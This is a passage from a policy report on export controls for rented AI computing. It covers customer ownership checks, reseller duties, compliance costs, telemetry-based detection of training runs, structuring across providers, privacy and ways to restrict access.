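The 25 per cent test is harder to apply when someone owns part of the customer through another company. Suppose a woman owns 60 per cent of a holding company that owns 40 per cent of the customer. Multiplying the two gives her a 24 per cent interest, which is below the threshold. But her majority in the holding company lets her direct its whole 40 per cent stake, which is above it. The draft does not say how to do the calculation, and a provider that only multiplied percentages would miss her. Any provider would also miss five relatives with 20 per cent each unless it found that one of them ran the business.

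A bigger problem for export purposes is that the test is designed to identify individuals, while the remote-access rule depends on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters. For example, a Delaware subsidiary might belong to a Shenzhen company that has thousands of shareholders but no individual with 25 per cent. The person with day-to-day control of the subsidiary may be a chief executive in California. The draft exempts an account if the customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons, a term that includes US companies and anybody located in the United States. The subsidiary might therefore be exempt from verification unless the provider decided that somebody at the parent had substantial control.

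*BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (Swanson, 2025) describes another test. The suspended rule adds together the stakes of listed owners, so a customer owned 30 per cent by one listed company and 20 per cent by another would come under the restrictions. Tracing either stake would not necessarily lead to an individual with 25 per cent. A provider therefore needs to record every company in the ownership chain above a large customer, with each one's percentage and headquarters, as well as the individuals at the top. It can then apply whichever test is in force without asking the customer again.

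Much of this information comes from the customer or from a register that copies what the customer filed. Egan and Heim expected shell companies to become less useful under a new US rule, due to take effect in January 2024, that required companies to disclose their owners to the Treasury. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so the register is now of little help in identifying who owns a Delaware shell company.

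The best-known test of ownership checks, *Global Shell Games* (2012), studied firms that set up companies, not cloud providers. The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers and sent more than 7,400 emails to some 3,700 of these firms in 182 countries. International standards required the firms to identify their customers. In 48 per cent of replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 per cent it asked for no identity documents at all. Firms in tax havens followed the standards more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain.

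The experiment is old, and it measured whether firms asked for documents, which is easier than checking whether they were true. It does not give an error rate for a cloud provider investigating a customer worth millions of dollars. But it is a good reason not to treat a certificate of incorporation as evidence that somebody has already checked the owners.

The provider can compensate by comparing independent facts. If a company reserves $40 million of computing but its declared owner has no visible source of money, the provider should ask who is paying. Egan and Heim propose that the provider demand an explanation when funding is unclear and cut off access if the customer gives none. They also suggest that government investigators do their own spot checks, which is realistic when only a few companies rent at that scale.

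### Passing the duty to resellers

Under the 2024 proposal, a US company that resells computing would count as a provider and need its own identification programme, though it could agree with its supplier to use the supplier's. BIS could not regulate foreign resellers as directly, so it put the duty on the US provider. The provider could not do business with a foreign reseller that lacked a suitable programme. It would have to certify its foreign resellers' programmes to BIS every year and give BIS a copy within ten days of a request. If it knew that a reseller had not fixed a failing programme, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

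The provider could check whether a reseller follows its written programme by picking accounts at random and asking for the evidence used to identify each customer. If the reseller had failed to identify a tenth of its customers, a sample of 30 would have about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one of them, by the calculation used earlier for missing chips. The contract would have to allow the inspection, and an independent auditor could carry it out if the reseller did not want the provider to see its customer list.

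The draft is inconsistent about whether foreign resellers must recheck their customers. Two provisions require a reseller's programme to include periodic review, but two others that list the programme's required contents leave it out. A reseller could reasonably claim that it only had to check customers once.

Customers can also go unidentified when capacity passes through more than one reseller. The preamble describes a foreign reseller as somebody with an account at a US provider. A second reseller that buys capacity from the first has no such account, so on this description the first must identify the second, but nobody has to identify the second one's customers. A rule can prevent this by requiring each reseller to impose the same duty on the next and to pass the registration number of the company that uses the chips up the chain. The provider could then also notice when one company rents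 400 H100s through each of two resellers.

### What the checks cost

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimated that identifying, verifying and recording one new customer would take an employee about 20 minutes and cost $39. It estimated the total cost of the proposal at $270,672 to $171.7 million a year. The range is wide mainly because BIS did not know how many companies resell computing. At the low end it counted 25 providers, and at the high end it added every telecommunications reseller in the country, for a total of 1,837.

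Fixed costs weigh more on small firms. By the lower estimates, a firm with 100 new foreign accounts a year would spend $3,894 on checking them, $4,872 on updating its programme and $1,729 on the annual certificate. That is about $105 an account, compared with $46 for a firm with 1,000 accounts and the same fixed costs. Letting resellers adopt their supplier's programme would help, since the supplier would do most of the updating.

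BIS's estimate leaves out repeat checks, although the draft requires them, because BIS multiplied the $39 by the number of new accounts only. If a provider spent 20 minutes a year checking each of 5,000 existing foreign customers, it would pay another $195,000.

Twenty minutes is also optimistic for checking a company with owners in several countries. If a proper investigation took ten hours, it would cost $1,180 at BIS's rate of $118 an hour. A provider renting out 758 H100s at $5 a chip-hour earns about that much in 19 minutes. But even the $39 check costs nearly two months' revenue from a customer that spends $20 a month on a web server. The burden therefore depends much more on the rule's threshold than on the number of questions it requires.

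Egan and Heim cite an estimate by LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance services, that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion in 2022 on complying with rules against financial crime. That figure covers much more than identity checks. Still, banks have to examine millions of ordinary customers, and a cloud rule without a threshold would put providers in a similar position.

### Fuller checks for the largest AI customers

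Egan and Heim would set their threshold at the amount of computing needed to train the most advanced AI models, because the amount used is a fair indicator of how advanced a model is. They also argue that a lower threshold would give the government more information than it could use. The cost would fall on companies that can afford it, since OpenAI's GPT-4, their example of a model at the threshold, cost an estimated $50 million to train.

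The two researchers accept that a computing threshold misses some dangerous work. Even in 2023, some models that raised concerns about biological and chemical weapons needed little computing, and the researchers would leave those models to other safeguards. Without measuring customer accounts, they predicted that most customers would be either far below the threshold or well above it, which would make borderline cases rare.

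A provider that counts chip-hours would also flag some models below the intended size. Egan and Heim note that developers make repeated attempts, so their total computing use may be two to four times that of the final training run. A developer whose final run needed only 2.5 × 10^25 operations might therefore reach a threshold of 10^26.

They wanted the government to review the threshold regularly, partly because they expected the computing used for training to keep doubling every six to 12 months. At that rate, the largest training runs would use 9 to 80 times as much computing in December 2026 as in October 2023, and a threshold that at first covered only a few developers could come to cover many.

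Above the threshold, the provider would report customers who fit the government's high-risk profile. Possible signs include owners or directors with strong links to a country of concern, large flows of data to such a country, and a request for far more computing than leading models normally need. Some innocent customers, such as a European laboratory whose research director also holds a post at a Chinese university, would match one of these signs, so the provider should investigate a match rather than refuse service on that ground alone.

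Egan and Heim also suggested combining their scheme with the 2021 executive order, so that every IaaS customer would get a light check and the largest would get a full one. This would handle small customers better than exempting them completely, because if an account grew, the provider would already have the customer's name and know who pays.

However, their threshold is too high for the remote-access rule, which applies from 758 H100s. An operator doesn't know whether a customer is a covered company until it has checked who owns the customer, so it has to investigate customers well before they reach that number. It might be suitable to start investigating at 512 H100s, or about 8 million TPP, since customers who want more than that usually have to negotiate with the provider anyway. The rule should state the figure in TPP, because only 148 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips add up to 8 million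 TPP. Smaller customers could simply declare their headquarters and ultimate parent when they sign up.

### The banking precedent for repeated checks

Banks work under a standard that makes customer identification a continuing duty. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that the Group of Seven set up in 1989, publishes 40 recommendations against money laundering and terrorist financing, which its members put into their own laws. Under Recommendation 10, on customer due diligence, a bank must identify and verify the customer, identify the beneficial owner, understand the purpose of the relationship, and continue its due diligence for as long as the relationship lasts.

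Throughout the relationship, the bank compares the customer's transactions with what it knows about the customer's business and risk, and it keeps its documents and information up to date. It must also repeat its checks if it begins to doubt what the customer told it earlier. For customers who joined before the duty existed, the bank carries out the checks at suitable times, based on each customer's importance and risk.

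A cloud provider can copy the second component almost unchanged. The first needs more adaptation, because a bank sees who pays whom, while a provider mainly sees how many chips a customer uses.

Recommendation 10 does not specify how often customer information must be updated. In 2020 the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network told banks that they had no general duty to update it on a fixed schedule, and that updates should depend on risk and normal monitoring. Many banks use fixed cycles anyway, with more frequent reviews for riskier customers, partly because a completed review is easy to show to an inspector.

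The history of banking regulation also shows that duties need enforcement. According to Egan and Heim, US banks largely ignored the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting requirements from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. Egan and Heim recommend substantial fines for compute providers that deliberately break the rules, and perhaps rewards for employees who report them.

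### Review dates and triggering events

The 2024 proposal combines both approaches but gives little detail. A provider's programme must require customers to report new beneficial owners and must provide for "periodic continued verification" of their information, but the draft does not set an interval. Its annual certificate confirms that the provider has reviewed its programme, and does not require the provider to recheck each customer.

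Fixed-date reviews are simple to schedule and audit, but a change in a customer's circumstances can go unnoticed until the next review. If changes are equally likely on any day, an annual review finds them after six months on average and after a year at worst. A review triggered by an event can find them within days if somebody notices the event.

| Event | How the provider learns of it | What to check again |
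|---|---|---|
| Change of owner | Notice from the customer, company registers, news | Whole ownership chain and the parent's headquarters |
| Change of payer | Billing records | Who the payer is and why it is paying |
| Change of reseller | Contracts and notices from resellers | The new reseller's programme and the end customer's identity |
| Sharp rise in capacity | Orders and meters | Purpose, funding and owners |
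| New sanctions listing | Published lists | Names of the customer, its owners and its payers |

The provider can see changes of payer and increases in capacity in its own records, and the government publishes new listings. A change of owner matters most under the remote-access rule, but it is the hardest event for the provider to see because it happens outside the contract. The other events can sometimes reveal it, since a new owner often takes over the company's bills or pays for an expansion.

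A provider can estimate the average delay in detecting ownership changes when it combines triggers with periodic reviews. If triggers catch a share p of changes after an average of d days, and a review every T days catches the rest, the average delay is p × d + (1 − p) × T ÷ 2. If triggers catch 80 per cent of changes after ten days and the provider also reviews every customer annually, the average is about 45 days. Quarterly reviews without triggers give nearly the same result.

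Annual reviews combined with triggered checks cost much less than quarterly reviews. Reviewing 1,000 customers every quarter takes 4,000 checks a year, which cost $156,000 at BIS's figure of $39 per check. Annual reviews plus one triggered check for every ten customers take 1,100 checks and cost about $43,000. However, triggers will miss most of the changes that somebody has tried to conceal, so the largest customers justify quarterly reviews as well as triggers.

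### A takeover in month five

Suppose a Singapore company reserves 900 H100s in Japan for two years from 1 January 2027. Its two founders own 40 per cent each and a local fund owns the rest. The cloud operator confirms this in the company register, finds none of the owners on a restricted-party list and opens the account. On 17 May, a company with its headquarters in Shenzhen buys all the shares.

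Nothing changes in the data centre, but the customer now has an ultimate parent in a D:5 country and is using 14.2 million TPP. The operator therefore needs a licence to keep supplying all 900 chips. When it finds out depends on the checks it has chosen:

| Check | Date of discovery | Days after the takeover | Operations supplied in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| At sign-up only | Not before the contract ends on 31 December 2028 | At least 594 | 1.8 × 10^25 |
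| Annual review | 1 January 2028 | 229 | 7.1 × 10^24 |
| Change of payer, if the parent pays the June bill | 1 June 2027 | 15 | 4.7 × 10^23 |
| Notice 30 days before a takeover | 17 April 2027 | 30 days before | None |

The last column assumes that all the chips run constantly at 40 per cent of their top speed. By the annual review, the Shenzhen company's new subsidiary could have finished seven jobs of 10^24 operations each.

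Advance notice works best, but 30 days is less than half the average wait for a licence. The operator would probably have to limit the customer to 757 chips on the day of the takeover and restore the rest if the licence were granted. Asking for longer notice would not always help, since companies often keep a takeover confidential until they sign the deal.

The 2024 proposal would require a customer to report when it adds beneficial owners. If no individual owned 25 per cent of the Shenzhen company, the customer might argue that it had none to add, even though its whole ownership had changed. A notice clause for AI computing should require the customer to report any change in its ultimate parent or in the headquarters of any company in its ownership chain.

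A dishonest customer would give no notice and keep paying from its old account. A weekly comparison with the Singapore register might still reveal the new shareholder. But if the founders had held their shares through a company in the British Virgin Islands and the buyer had bought that company instead, the name in the Singapore register would stay the same. Even the annual review would then reveal the takeover only if the operator asked for fresh evidence about every company in the chain. If the operator only asked the customer to confirm its old answers, it could miss the takeover for the full two years.

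If the new parent were on the Entity List, ordinary name screening would miss it too, because the customer's own name would not be on the list. Screening the owners' names would help only after the operator had recorded the new parent. If the Affiliates Rule were in force again by May 2027, the Singapore company would face the same restrictions as its parent from the day of the takeover.

An operator that saw the June payment arrive from Shenzhen and asked no questions would have trouble arguing later that it lacked knowledge. BIS can infer knowledge from a conscious disregard of known facts, and the payment would be in the operator's records.

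## Monitoring use during the contract

Tracing a customer's owners does not tell a provider what the customer does with the chips. The provider's billing and maintenance records show some of this. It has to infer the rest, and researchers have only recently begun to measure how often such inferences are wrong.

### What a provider can observe

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines what providers can learn without opening customers' files. It draws on privacy policies, public data and six interviews with providers. The table groups its findings.

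| Record | What it shows | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip type, number of chips, hours of use | The most computing the customer can have done | Hardly, because the provider assigns the chips and bills for them |
| Network layout and traffic between machines | Whether the machines are working on one job | Partly, at a cost in speed |
| Traffic into and out of the data centre | Whether outside machines or users are involved | Partly |
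| Power draw | How hard the chips are working | Partly, at a cost in efficiency |
| Counters on each chip | How busy its processor and memory are | Partly, at a cost in speed |
| Code, data and settings | The task itself | Providers do not normally look |

The network layout can help indicate whether a customer is training a large model. Training one efficiently across a thousand chips requires a fast network between them, and the provider knows whether it supplied one because it set up the connections.

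A provider has to infer what a customer is doing with a linked cluster. Heim and colleagues expected a large training run to keep the chips steadily busy, produce regular patterns of traffic between machines and exchange little data with the internet. Demand for a public chatbot would rise and fall during the day, and the chatbot would constantly send replies to outside users. A provider that sees three weeks of steady activity with little outside traffic can reasonably conclude that the customer is training a model.

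Estimates of how much computing a customer has done depend heavily on the assumed rate of utilisation. If a customer runs 10,000 H100s for 90 days, the total is about 3.1 × 10^25 operations at 40 per cent utilisation and 7.7 × 10^25 at full utilisation. Counters on the chips would narrow that range. A threshold set in operations must also specify their numerical precision, because an H100 can perform about twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones in the same time.

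### Experiments on recognising training

In each training step, the model processes some data (the forward pass), then the computer works out how to change each weight (the backward pass) and changes the weights (the optimiser update). Running a finished model, known as inference, needs only the forward pass. The backward pass takes about twice as much computing as the forward pass, so training uses roughly three times as much energy as inference on the same amount of text.

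*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested whether a program could recognise training from nine readings that Nvidia chips provide without slowing down, including power, temperature and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari took the readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, from a laptop model to the B200 used in data centres. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as graphics and cryptocurrency mining.

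The program distinguished training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy, using 30 seconds of readings. It identified 98.9 per cent of training and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of other work. Its accuracy was at least 99.4 per cent on types of chip it had not learned from.

More than 60 per cent of the runs in the experiment were training. At a provider where training is rare, the same error rates would make a much larger share of alerts false. Suppose a provider classifies 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are training. The program would catch 99 of those and wrongly flag about 303 of the other 9,900, so about three in four alerts would be false. The provider could require stronger evidence before raising an alert, though it would then miss more training, or it could classify only the jobs of its largest customers. With 40 such customers, half of them training models, it would expect less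 than one false alarm in a round of checks.

Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds disguising training and improving the program to detect it. They tested each of 20 families of disguise on a version of the program that had learned only from the others. The program detected at least 99.6 per cent of the disguised training that used several chips. In the last round, they assumed that the evader had a copy of the previous program and knew how it worked. Detection of that round's disguises fell to between 43 and 87 per cent when the program had not learned from them.

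The results for several chips are encouraging for cloud rules, which mostly concern large jobs. But the largest machines in the experiment had eight chips, and all the runs used about 117 chip-hours in total, which 800 chips would use in nine minutes. Nobody has published a comparable test on thousands of chips in a working data centre with ordinary customers. Heim and colleagues had raised similar concerns about earlier classifiers, one of which reached 95 per cent accuracy. They warned that real customers' software is less uniform than researchers' test jobs and that a 5 per cent error rate might be too high for reports to a regulator.

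A provider can also measure power from outside the machine. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200 and measured the current ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their program separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models it had not seen. The optimiser update was the easiest part of training to recognise.

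Disguise reduced detection in this experiment too. Gargiulo and Kulp made another 680 recordings with four kinds of disguise. They tested the program on each kind after it had learned from the other three, and it detected three of the four at least 99 per cent of the time. The remaining kind mixed inference with short bursts of a lighter form of training that changes only a small set of weights. The program detected it 48 to 88 per cent of the time, and adding a rule for detecting the brief drop in power during the optimiser update raised this to at least 98 per cent. The probe covered one chip and models of at most 21 billion parameters, so the figures may not hold for other hardware.

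The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. If the same slowdown applied to the 10^26-operation run priced earlier at $350 million, disguising it would raise the cost to between about $490 million and $1.1 billion. Chip-hours would rise in the same proportion, so the customer would reach any chip-hour limit sooner. A customer with enough money might still pay that, and the slowdown could be different for a very large run.

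Providers could start from what customers say they are doing, as in the end-user statement with figures proposed earlier. The method in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) compares a GPU's supply current with the work its user has declared. One of its detectors learns without examples of AI training, disguised workloads or non-AI work, which could help it catch new disguises. However, the reported detection rates exclude five-second periods that contain only part of a training step, so they do not show how well the method handles such periods.

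All these methods could become less useful for regulation as AI changes. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for rules as developers get more from fine-tuning and from using extra computing when a model answers. A rule that counted only training would then miss an increasingly important use of the chips. Counting all of a customer's computing avoids this problem, but it also covers many customers who run finished models.

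### Whole machines, encryption and confidential computing

When a customer rents a virtual machine, the provider's software usually runs underneath it and can read the chip's counters. A customer that rents a whole machine installs its own operating system and can interfere with those readings. Rahman and Tajdari assume that the customer does not control the host machine's operating system, so their accuracy figures do not directly apply to whole-machine rentals. If an evader does control it, they say, the hardware must protect the counters, sign the readings and confirm that nobody has replaced the monitoring program.

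Current chips offer few such guarantees. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores what a monitor could measure without trusting the chip or the machine around it. Its tests time calculations and memory access, because other work on the chip changes how long these take. The tests show that a chip is busy, but not what it is doing.

A provider that rents out a whole machine still controls its network and power supply. It can measure power at the socket and traffic at the network switch without the customer's help. It could also fit a current probe like the one in Gargiulo and Kulp's experiment. Unlike an outside inspector, who would need permission to enter the building, the provider already owns the machine.

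Encryption hides the contents of files and network traffic. The provider can still see how much data the customer sends, when, and to which address, though the customer can hide the final destination behind an intermediate server.

Confidential computing extends this protection to code and data while the chip is processing them, by keeping them in a protected part of the chip. It could also help a provider check a customer's claims by producing signed evidence about a job without revealing the rest of the job. For example, a customer might prove that it had run a required safety test. Heim and colleagues cautioned that nobody had fully validated these techniques in commercial use. Until then, a rule could require customers who rent large numbers of whole machines to declare how they use them and accept measurements taken from outside the machines.

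### Four roles for a provider

Heim and colleagues propose that providers take on four roles in regulating AI:

- As *securers*, they protect data centres and networks so that nobody steals a customer's model.
- As *record keepers*, they store information about customers and their use of computing.
- As *verifiers*, they check who a customer is, what type of work it does and how much computing it uses.
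- As *enforcers*, they limit or refuse service to customers who break the rules.

They considered record-keeping and cutting off an account highly feasible, since providers already do both. They thought providers could probably recognise large training and inference jobs, but could not yet check a customer's training data or model without seeing them. They judged that good existing security measures would stop most opportunistic attackers but almost certainly not hackers working for a government. They based these 2024 judgements on interviews and earlier research. The 2026 experiments support the judgement about recognising training, at least on a small scale.

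A provider may be a poor verifier if it has a stake in the customer's success. Google trains models in its own data centres, and Microsoft and Amazon have close financial ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Heim and colleagues recommend outside scrutiny in such cases, because the provider and the customer both gain from fast progress and could agree to report falsely.

Some ways of verifying a customer's use are much harder than others. Comparing the customer's declared total with its bill takes simple arithmetic, while finding disguised training requires a classifier and somebody to investigate its alerts. A rule should therefore state separately whether providers must keep usage records, report customers who cross a threshold, and look for suspicious use.

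### Records, threshold reports and suspicion

A useful record of use would list the customer, the chip type, the number of chips, the hours, the location and how the machines were connected. It would cost little to keep. A data centre with 10,000 chips that wrote one line per chip every hour would produce 87.6 million lines a year, or less than 9 gigabytes at 100 bytes a line. Reading nine counters on every chip once a second would produce about 2.8 trillion readings a year, or more than 11 terabytes at four bytes each. The provider could still afford to store these readings, but it would have much more sensitive information to protect.

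A provider that must report customers who cross a usage threshold has to measure their use and list the accounts to count together. Two providers with the same records should agree on whether a customer crossed the threshold, and an auditor can check the result. But customers who know the threshold can stay just below it.

A duty to look for suspicious use requires judgement. The provider might notice that a customer who declared a weather model has traffic that looks like language-model training, or that three new companies with the same payer run similar jobs. An inspector can easily prove that a record is missing, but proving that a provider should have been suspicious is much harder. Providers that fear penalties may report every doubtful case.

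US banks have all three duties. They keep records, report cash transactions above $10,000, and file suspicious-activity reports when they detect possible crime, normally within 30 days. They may not tell the customer about a suspicious-activity report, and the law protects them from lawsuits over it. In fiscal year 2023, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network received about 20.8 million cash reports and 4.6 million suspicious-activity reports (about 12,600 a day).

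Evidence on the usefulness of banks' monitoring alerts is mixed. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, surveyed 19 banks that had reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 suspicious-activity reports the previous year. At the banks that tracked follow-up, investigators asked for more information on a median of 4 per cent of reports. If that rate applied to the whole sample, about one alert in 625 led to an enquiry.

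The trade group wanted lighter rules, and follow-up enquiries understate how much investigators use the reports, because investigators can search the database without contacting the bank. GAO surveyed staff at six federal law-enforcement agencies and found that more than 72 per cent had used banks' reports in their work between 2015 and 2018. The survey, which also covered cash reports, shows that the database is valuable to investigators, but it did not measure how many of the individual reports anyone needed.

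A cloud rule could produce far fewer reports than banking rules do if it covered only large customers. But banks can learn what money laundering looks like from decades of criminal cases, while compute providers have hardly any confirmed cases of prohibited AI training, so their early reports would involve a lot of guesswork. A government could begin with usage records and threshold reports, and require suspicion reports only for listed signs, such as a large job that contradicts the customer's declaration. It should also tell providers which reports were useful so that they can improve their alerts.

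### Capacity and cumulative use

Reporting thresholds, like the limits compared earlier, can apply to capacity at one time or to cumulative use. The US order that President Trump revoked in January 2025 used both. It required companies to report training runs of more than 10^26 operations and clusters with fast internal networks capable of more than 10^20 operations a second. About 101,000 H100s at full speed reach that capacity.

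The table shows how long different numbers of H100s would take to perform 10^26 operations at 40 per cent of their top speed of about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second each.

| H100s | Operations a year | Time to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 10 years |
| 5,000 | 6.2 × 10^25 | 19 months |
| 32,500 | 4.1 × 10^26 | 90 days |
| 101,000 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 29 days |

Heim and colleagues estimate that a developer would need about 60,000 H100s at 34 per cent utilisation to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations in 90 days. By the calculation used here, about 38,000 would be enough, and 60,000 would complete about 1.6 × 10^26 operations. A regulator that used the 60,000 figure could miss customers who reach the threshold with far fewer chips.

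A covered company with 800 H100s exceeds the remote-access rule's threshold of 12 million TPP as soon as it has access to them, but would not reach 10^26 operations until the eleventh year. The capacity threshold therefore gives much earlier warning, but it also applies to a customer that needs the chips for only one afternoon.

The effect of a cumulative threshold depends heavily on the counting period. If the count reset every January, a customer could run 8,000 H100s continuously and stay just below 10^26 operations each year, while performing nearly twice that many over two years. If the count never reset, a company running a chatbot on 5,000 chips would reach the threshold after 19 months without training anything. A rolling count over two or three years would reduce the first problem, and counting training separately would reduce the second, to the extent that the provider can recognise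 training.

The capability that developers can achieve with 10^26 operations also rises as training methods improve. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, cite estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. If that held for three years, a model that needed 10^26 operations in October 2023 would need about 3.7 × 10^24 in October 2026. A customer with 800 H100s could perform that many in about 135 days.

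### Structuring

Structuring means splitting use across accounts or providers so that each part stays below a threshold. The term comes from banking, where people divide cash deposits to avoid the report required above $10,000. A developer could split a training run by moving a partly trained model from one provider to the next, or by using several providers at once and periodically combining the results.

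A provider can add up the use of all its customers with the same ultimate parent, but if the accounts are spread across several providers, no single company sees the total. Heim and colleagues argue that setting the threshold just above today's largest models makes it impractical to evade by splitting a run across providers, because the next generation usually needs about ten times as much computing. To keep each share below a threshold of 10^26 operations, a developer would have to divide a run of 10^27 operations among more than ten providers, but could divide a run of 1.5 × 10^26 between two.

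Seferis and Fist propose a way to detect split jobs using records that providers mostly have already. Providers would report large jobs to a regulator under a customer identifier instead of a name. The regulator would add up successive jobs by the same customer, and simultaneous ones if they exchanged large amounts of data. It would check the total number of operations and the rate, and inspect the customer if either was too high.

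The rate matters because a patient developer could keep each job small. Seferis and Fist assume that a developer wants to finish training a leading model within 18 months, so they would set the limit low enough that training takes at least three years. For a run of 10^26 operations, the limit would be about 2,700 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation. The regulator would also have to look at jobs well below the final threshold, and they suggest starting at 10^24 operations. A customer with 800 H100s performs that many operations in 37 days, so the scheme would collect information on many ordinary businesses.

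Seferis and Fist reason through possible cases and do not test the method on real or simulated providers. They assume that fewer than ten providers can support the training of a leading model, that these providers know who their customers are, and that they report to a common body. Many more providers could rent out 800 chips. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that the method would fail if developers could train parts of a model almost independently, exchanging very little data.

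Newer training methods have made this more of a concern. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), the separate clusters of computers that trained the model INTELLECT-1 combined their results only once every 38 minutes. Suppose two clusters exchanged 200 gigabytes that often, enough for a model of 100 billion parameters stored at two bytes each. The average rate would be about 0.7 gigabits a second, which might not stand out at a large data centre. The regular timing could still reveal what the customer was doing, although the customer could vary the intervals.

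Some countermeasures do not require providers to recognise a job. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) recommends registering clusters above a certain computing speed or amount of chip memory. It also suggests tracking chips, tracing money and encouraging whistleblowers. A developer that pays five providers through five companies may hide its jobs from all of them, but investigators could still trace the payments, and the people who approve the invoices could report them.

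Heim and Egan suggest that the Commerce Department collect totals every six months showing how much computing US providers supply to each region. A sudden rise in smaller rentals could be a sign of structuring, or of a country moving minor jobs abroad to free its own chips for training. The totals would be more useful if providers counted customers by the country of their ultimate parent.

### Private set intersection

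Providers could find shared customers more directly by exchanging customer lists, but this would reveal trade secrets and could breach competition law. Heim and Egan propose private set intersection, a cryptographic method for finding the names that appear on two lists without revealing the other names. A provider would learn only that one of its customers near the threshold also uses a significant amount of computing elsewhere.

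One common version works as follows:

1. Providers A and B each convert every customer's registration number into a large number, h, by the same public method.
2. Provider A raises each h to a secret power, a, and provider B does the same with its own secret power, b. Both use a form of arithmetic in which nobody can feasibly work backwards to h.
3. They exchange the results, and each raises the other's numbers to its own secret power.
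4. A shared customer produces the same final number on both lists, because (h^a)^b equals (h^b)^a.

The basic method reveals a match but not how much computing the customer uses. Providers can partly solve this by listing only customers above a set fraction of the threshold. If the fraction is one-tenth, a customer that stays off every list needs more than ten providers to exceed the threshold. A more elaborate version could add up the customer's use without revealing the separate amounts.

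The method works only if both providers enter the same identifier for the same customer. A company that rents through two subsidiaries with different registration numbers would produce no match, so providers should enter the ultimate parent's number. Identifying the parent depends on the ownership checks described earlier, and a false ownership document would make both the checks and the matching fail.

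The workload also grows with the number of providers. If every provider compares lists with every other, ten providers need 45 comparisons and 100 need 4,950. With that many providers, it would be simpler for each to send coded records to the regulator. Heim and Egan note that passing information only from companies to the government could also ease competition concerns, but it would give the government a much fuller picture of who uses what.

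### Privacy and trade secrets

Even a basic usage record can reveal business secrets. If a competitor learned that a developer had gone from using 5,000 linked chips to 30,000, it could guess that a new model was coming. Some of the providers that would collect this information develop rival models or have invested in a rival. The customer might have no practical alternative, because few providers can supply 30,000 chips.

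Detailed monitoring also creates a security risk. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies in which attackers used physical signals from chips to recover the design and weights of AI models, and others in which attackers reconstructed users' text by observing which parts of a model had processed it. A provider that stored such signals to detect training would therefore be keeping material that could help someone steal the model or read its users' messages, even if the provider had promised not to look at customers' data.

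Foreign customers have reason to worry about the government as well. US authorities used foreign-intelligence powers to access at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts in 2022, according to Heim and colleagues, and a 2017 Chinese law requires companies to help the country's intelligence services. The European Court of Justice has twice struck down agreements on sending personal data to the United States because they did not adequately protect Europeans' privacy. A hospital in Berlin could reasonably object if its American provider had to report unusual use to the US government, particularly if the provider could not tell the hospital. A later government could also demand any records kept for purposes unrelated to AI safety or export control.

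Heim and Egan reply that providers already collect usage data for billing, so controls based on it need not reduce privacy. The customer knows that the provider counts its chips and hours, because the provider bills by them. Heim and colleagues add that European data-protection law protects individuals more strictly than companies, and that their scheme concerns a few large corporate customers. Rahman and Tajdari similarly describe their once-a-second readings as independent of the content of a job.

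The reply is convincing for usage records that stay with the provider. It is weaker when the provider has to give them to a government, because a customer that shares information for billing has not agreed to share it with an intelligence agency. It does not cover current probes, since billing does not require ten million readings a second. Heim and colleagues accept part of this objection. They want providers to state in their terms of service how they will collect and use detailed measurements, and suggest that providers report to the government only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation.

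A rule can limit the loss of privacy by having providers collect only as much detail as each duty requires. Hourly totals are enough for usage records and threshold reports. For active detection, the monitoring program could run inside the data centre, keep only its conclusion and delete the raw readings within days unless they led to an alert. The law could also bar the provider's own AI developers from seeing customers' records and require a court order before the government used those records for any other purpose.

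## Restricting or ending access during the contract

When an alert suggests that a customer is breaking the rules, the provider must decide whether to do nothing, restrict the customer's access or end it. This ability to intervene is much of the case for cloud controls. Heim and Egan write that rented computing power "can be restricted or shut off at any stage", whereas revoking an export licence stops only the chips that the buyer has not yet received.

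A cloud provider can technically close a customer's connection in minutes. But it may not have enough evidence to justify doing so, and it may owe the customer compensation if it is wrong. It may also act too late, after the customer has copied its work to another data centre.

### Five possible responses

The mildest response is a question, and the most severe are ending the contract and reporting the customer to the government. A rule could set the following conditions for each:

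| Response | Evidence | Who decides | Speed | How to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question to the customer | One unexplained mismatch, such as use far above the forecast | Compliance staff | Same day, with five days to reply | Record the answer and close the enquiry |
| Cap on capacity | No adequate reply, or proof that the customer has crossed a legal limit | Head of compliance | Hours | Lift the cap after a good explanation or a licence |
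| Suspension | Two independent pieces of evidence of a serious breach, or an attack in progress | Senior manager outside the sales department | Minutes | Restart the machines; the suspension lapses after 15 days unless renewed |
| Termination | A breach that is more likely than not, after the customer has replied, or a legal ban on serving it | Panel with an outside member | After a notice period, or at once if the law requires it | New contract if chips are available, and compensation |
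| Notice to the authorities | Reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, or a reporting threshold | Legal officer | Days, or the same day if there is immediate danger | Send a correction |

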